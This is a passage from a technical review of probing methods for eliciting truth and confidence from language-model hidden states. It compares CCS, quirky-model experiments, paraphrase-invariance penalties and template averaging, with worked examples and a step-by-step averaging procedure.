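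Cluster-Norm did not remove the effect of the template. Laurito and colleagues trained and compared separate probes under three templates to judge answers designed to test common misconceptions. One template was plain, a "literal" one included instructions to research carefully and avoid common myths, and a "professor" one attributed the same instructions to a Professor Smith.

| Accuracy, Mistral 7B | Plain | Literal | Professor |
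|---|---|---|---|
| CCS | 0.66 | 0.73 | 0.76 |
| CCS with Cluster-Norm | 0.65 | 0.74 | 0.76 |
| Logistic regression with labels | 0.81 | 0.81 | 0.81 |

Laurito and colleagues attribute the differences to the knowledge feature itself, since a prompt can make a model simulate a more or less knowledgeable speaker. The last row suggests a simpler explanation. If probes trained on labels do equally well under all three templates, the hidden states contain the information each time, and only its prominence changes. Changes in prominence affect CCS but need not affect probes trained on labels.

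This weakness persists in newer work. Canavan, Shrivastava and colleagues (2026), in *Three Concrete Challenges and Two Hopes for the Safety of Unsupervised Elicitation*, tested CCS and other unsupervised methods on Llama 3.1. In one test, the prompt asked about either the factual accuracy or the political leaning of a public statement. Most methods did well on political leaning and poorly on accuracy, because political leaning was the more prominent feature. Combining several unsupervised predictors helped only partly. The methods also did worse when one class far outnumbered the other in the training data, as would often happen for P(IK), for example on PopQA, where models get most questions wrong.

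### Mixed templates on "quirky" models

*Eliciting Latent Knowledge from "Quirky" Language Models* (Mallen, Brumley and colleagues, 2023) has the clearest comparison of one template with many. Mallen, Brumley and colleagues fine-tuned models to answer correctly when the prompt contained the name "Alice" and to make systematic errors when it contained "Bob". In Bob's version of addition, for example, the first digit of a sum is one too high, so 23 + 45 = 78 counts as true. They trained truth probes on Alice's easy questions and tested them on Bob's hard ones.

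They measure the share of the gap between a floor and a ceiling that a probe recovers, as in Garg's formula. The floor is the AUROC of a probe trained on Bob's labels in Bob's prompts, and the ceiling is the AUROC of one trained on true labels in Alice's prompts. A share of 1 means the probe ranks Bob's statements by truth as well as the ceiling probe ranks Alice's, and 0 means it does no better than the floor probe, which has learned Bob's errors.

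The "single" setup uses the same template for every question in a dataset. The "mixed" setup gives each question one of at least ten varied templates at random. The "standardised" setup also varies the text but always ends with the question "Is the statement factually correct?" The table gives the share recovered with Mistral 7B. The principal-component method uses the direction of greatest variance.

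| Probe | Single | Mixed | Standardised |
|---|---|---|---|
| **With labels** | | | |
| Logistic regression | 0.63 | 0.70 | 0.57 |
| Difference of averages | 0.74 | 0.74 | 0.78 |
| Linear discriminant analysis | 0.70 | 0.73 | 0.48 |
| Logistic regression, contrast pairs | 0.87 | 0.83 | 0.65 |
| Difference of averages, contrast pairs | 0.87 | 0.71 | 0.78 |
| **Without labels** | | | |
| CCS | 0.67 | −0.01 | 0.52 |
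| CCS, trained on all questions | 0.23 | −0.05 | 0.39 |
| Principal component | 0.59 | 0.06 | 0.64 |
| Principal component, trained on all questions | 0.35 | −0.05 | 0.67 |
| **Average of all nine** | 0.63 | 0.41 | 0.61 |

Mixing templates lowers the overall average from 0.63 to 0.41. About 95 percent of that fall comes from the unsupervised probes, whose average drops from 0.46 to −0.01, while the average for the labelled probes drops only from 0.76 to 0.74. The standard closing question raises the unsupervised average to 0.56 but lowers the labelled average to 0.65, so it helps only CCS and similar methods.

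CCS may have collapsed because Mallen and colleagues removed only the information about which answer word ended the prompt. Burns and colleagues also normalised each template separately, and their CCS probes worked with many templates. Without this step, differences between templates may have become the most prominent feature in the mixed data, and the shared closing question may have reduced those differences. Running CCS on the mixed data with separate normalisation would test this explanation.

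Uncertainty probes are normally trained with labels, so the upper half of the table is more relevant to them. There, mixing templates neither hurts nor helps much. The rise from 0.63 to 0.70 for logistic regression corresponds to an AUROC of about 0.81 under the single template and 0.82 under the mixture. These results come from one model. The mixed setup also varied the templates in both training and testing, so the experiment does not show whether a probe trained on a mixture performs better on a template it has never seen, which is the main reason to train on a mixture.

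The choice of templates probably matters more than their number. Ten rewordings of "answer briefly" would add little variety, since Poulis and colleagues found similar weight vectors under differently worded instructions. A better mixture would include prompts with and without instructions, in different layouts.

### A penalty for scoring paraphrases differently

Training on several templates doesn't explicitly require a probe to give their versions of a question the same score. A team at the research group EleutherAI added that requirement in VINC (variance, invariance, negative covariance) and its successor VINC-S, where the S stands for supervision. VINC-S looks for a weight vector *w* of length 1 that maximises

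α·*V* − β·*I* − γ·*N* + σ·*S*

*V* is the variance of the scores between different statements, after averaging the hidden states of each statement's paraphrases. *I* is the average variance between paraphrases of the same statement. *N* is twice the covariance between the scores of statements and those of their negations, which is negative when one tends to be high where the other is low. *S* measures how far apart true and false statements score on average, and computing it requires some labels. The four weights α, β, γ and σ are set by hand (σ here is not the squeezing function).

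Suppose one direction has a variance of 4 between statements and 3 between paraphrases, while another has 3 and 0.2. With α = 1 and the other weights at zero, the first direction scores higher, 4 to 3. If β is also 1, the paraphrase variance is subtracted, and the second direction scores higher, 2.8 to 1. The objective is quadratic in *w*, so the best *w* is the leading eigenvector of one matrix. The method therefore avoids the random starting points that make CCS unreliable.

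EleutherAI tested VINC-S on the quirky models, again training on Alice's easy questions and testing on Bob's hard ones. With standardised templates, the best settings reached an average AUROC of 0.648 over all layers, compared with 0.63 for the difference of averages and 0.611 for the principal-component method. The negation term hurt performance on average over all layers. The team calls the project's empirical side largely unsuccessful and concludes that paraphrase invariance "might be slightly useful".

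The test may have underestimated the penalty's benefit, because the evaluation also included two other steps that reduce the variation the penalty is meant to reduce. EleutherAI removed linear information about which paraphrase a hidden state came from, and averaged every probe's scores over all paraphrases. The penalty might help more when a probe must score a single wording, but EleutherAI reports only averaged scores. It also measured AUROC and not how much individual scores varied, so the penalty could have made scores steadier without raising AUROC.

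For a P(IK) probe, a developer could add a similar penalty to logistic regression:

loss = prediction error + λ · (average variance of a question's raw scores across wordings)

The penalty should cover only wordings under which the model is equally likely to be right, because otherwise it penalizes the probe for detecting a real change in that likelihood. A large λ can reduce the variance just by shrinking *w*, which creates the same scale problem as Platt scaling. VINC-S avoids this by fixing the length of *w*. With logistic regression, the developer should divide the spread of scores within questions by the spread between questions before concluding that the penalty has worked.

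### Averaging confidence from output probabilities

*Self-Aware Knowledge Probing* gives the most detailed comparison of ways to combine confidence over templates. Despite the title, it uses the probabilities models assign to text, not their hidden states. It covers 7,731 facts, each with five templates and a fixed list of possible answers. For each template, the model assigns a likelihood to the statement completed with each answer, such as "Balach Marri died in Afghanistan" or the same statement with "Iran". Rescaling these likelihoods to sum to 1 gives the confidence in each answer.

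Suppose three templates favour Afghanistan, with confidences of 0.9, 0.8 and 0.7, and two favour Iran, with 0.6 and 0.5. If the final answer is Afghanistan, the three combined measures are:

- **Average confidence**, which counts templates that favour another answer as zero: (0.9 + 0.8 + 0.7)/5 = 0.48.
- **Answer frequency**, the share of templates that favour the answer: 3/5 = 0.60.
- **Entropy confidence**, 1 minus an entropy. The average confidences of the two answers, 0.80 and 0.55, become shares of 0.59 and 0.41, which gives 1 − 0.68 = 0.32.

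The table shows Brier scores, where lower is better.

| Model | One template | Average confidence | Answer frequency | Entropy confidence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 7B | 0.133 | 0.083 | 0.124 | 0.144 |
| OPT 6.7B | 0.187 | 0.110 | 0.191 | 0.163 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 0.130 | 0.076 | 0.110 | 0.316 |
| Qwen3.5 9B | 0.155 | 0.095 | 0.153 | 0.320 |

Average confidence had the lowest Brier score for every model in the study. For four models, it also cut the calibration error from 0.08–0.15 to 0.02–0.05. The paper concludes that agreement between answers is not enough to capture confidence.

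The entropy result is weak evidence for that conclusion, because the formula ignores how many templates yield each answer. If all the confidences are equal, a split of four to one gets the same score as a split of three to two. With natural logarithms, the score can fall below zero when the templates yield three different answers.

The advantage of averaging is also hard to interpret. When templates disagree, the procedure selects the answer with the lowest confidence, which in the example is Iran, with an average of (0.6 + 0.5)/5 = 0.22. Such answers will often be wrong, and a low score for a wrong answer improves the Brier score. The combined measures may therefore score different answers from the single-template measure, and part of the gain could come from this selection. Counting disagreements as zero also lowers scores that were generally too high, and ordinary recalibration of a single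 template might achieve some of this improvement.

An alternative that takes less compute is to use a single template and measure the gap between the confidences of the best and second-best answers. For Llama 3.1 8B, this gap had a calibration error of 0.040, slightly better than the 0.048 for average confidence, but a worse Brier score (0.126 against 0.076).

There is much less direct evidence on averaged probe scores. EleutherAI reports that "ensembling has a large effect on probe performance", but it uses "ensembling" to mean both averaging over paraphrases and subtracting the score of the negated statement, and it gives no separate figure for averaging. No published study appears to have compared a P(IK) probe's single-template scores with its average over several templates.

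### A procedure for averaging

A developer who wants to try averaging could proceed as follows:

1. Write about ten equivalent templates that differ in instructions, layout and labels, and have a person check them. Use six for training and keep four for testing.
2. Ask every training question under all six templates and label each answer separately. If each question had only one template, the probe could mistake a difference in difficulty for a difference in wording.
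3. Train one probe with labels on the combined data. For comparison, train another on a single template with the same number of examples.
4. Test both probes on new questions under the four held-out templates. Report AUROC for each template and for all of them together, along with the item-level shift.
5. Choose *K* templates for use, average the raw scores of each question, and recalibrate the average on separate labelled questions asked with the same *K* templates.
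6. Report the standard deviation of the *K* raw scores beside the recalibrated probability.

If the comparison in step 4 shows that the probe trained on six templates already gives stable scores across the held-out templates, averaging is unnecessary and one pass is enough.

Recalibration has to come after averaging, because even an average of well-calibrated scores can be underconfident. A chatbot normally writes its answer under one template, so the labels used for recalibration should record whether that answer is correct. Otherwise, if the average includes templates under which the model does much worse, it would estimate the model's success in situations that never occur.

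The spread of scores across templates can distinguish questions that have the same average. Suppose one question has raw scores of 0.8, 0.9, 1.0, 1.1 and 1.2, and another has −0.8, 0.3, 1.0, 1.9 and 2.6. Both average 1.0, or a probability of 0.73 before recalibration. Single templates would give probabilities between 0.69 and 0.77 for the first question and between 0.31 and 0.93 for the second. The system could send the second question to a person or compare the model's answers under several wordings. A small spread does not prove that the score is right, since all the templates may share an error.

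With *K* = 5, each reading takes five forward passes, but these can run in parallel, and a P(IK) probe still avoids generating text. Training also takes more compute. With 2,000 questions and six templates, the model must process 12,000 prompts and produce 12,000 answers for labelling, six times as many as with one template.

A system could save compute by running the extra templates only when the first score is close to its threshold. If that happens for 20 percent of questions, the average falls from 5 passes per question to 1 + 0.2 × 4 = 1.8. This is riskier for a probe whose scores vary more between templates, such as SAPLMA, because even an extreme first score may fall on the other side of the threshold under another template.
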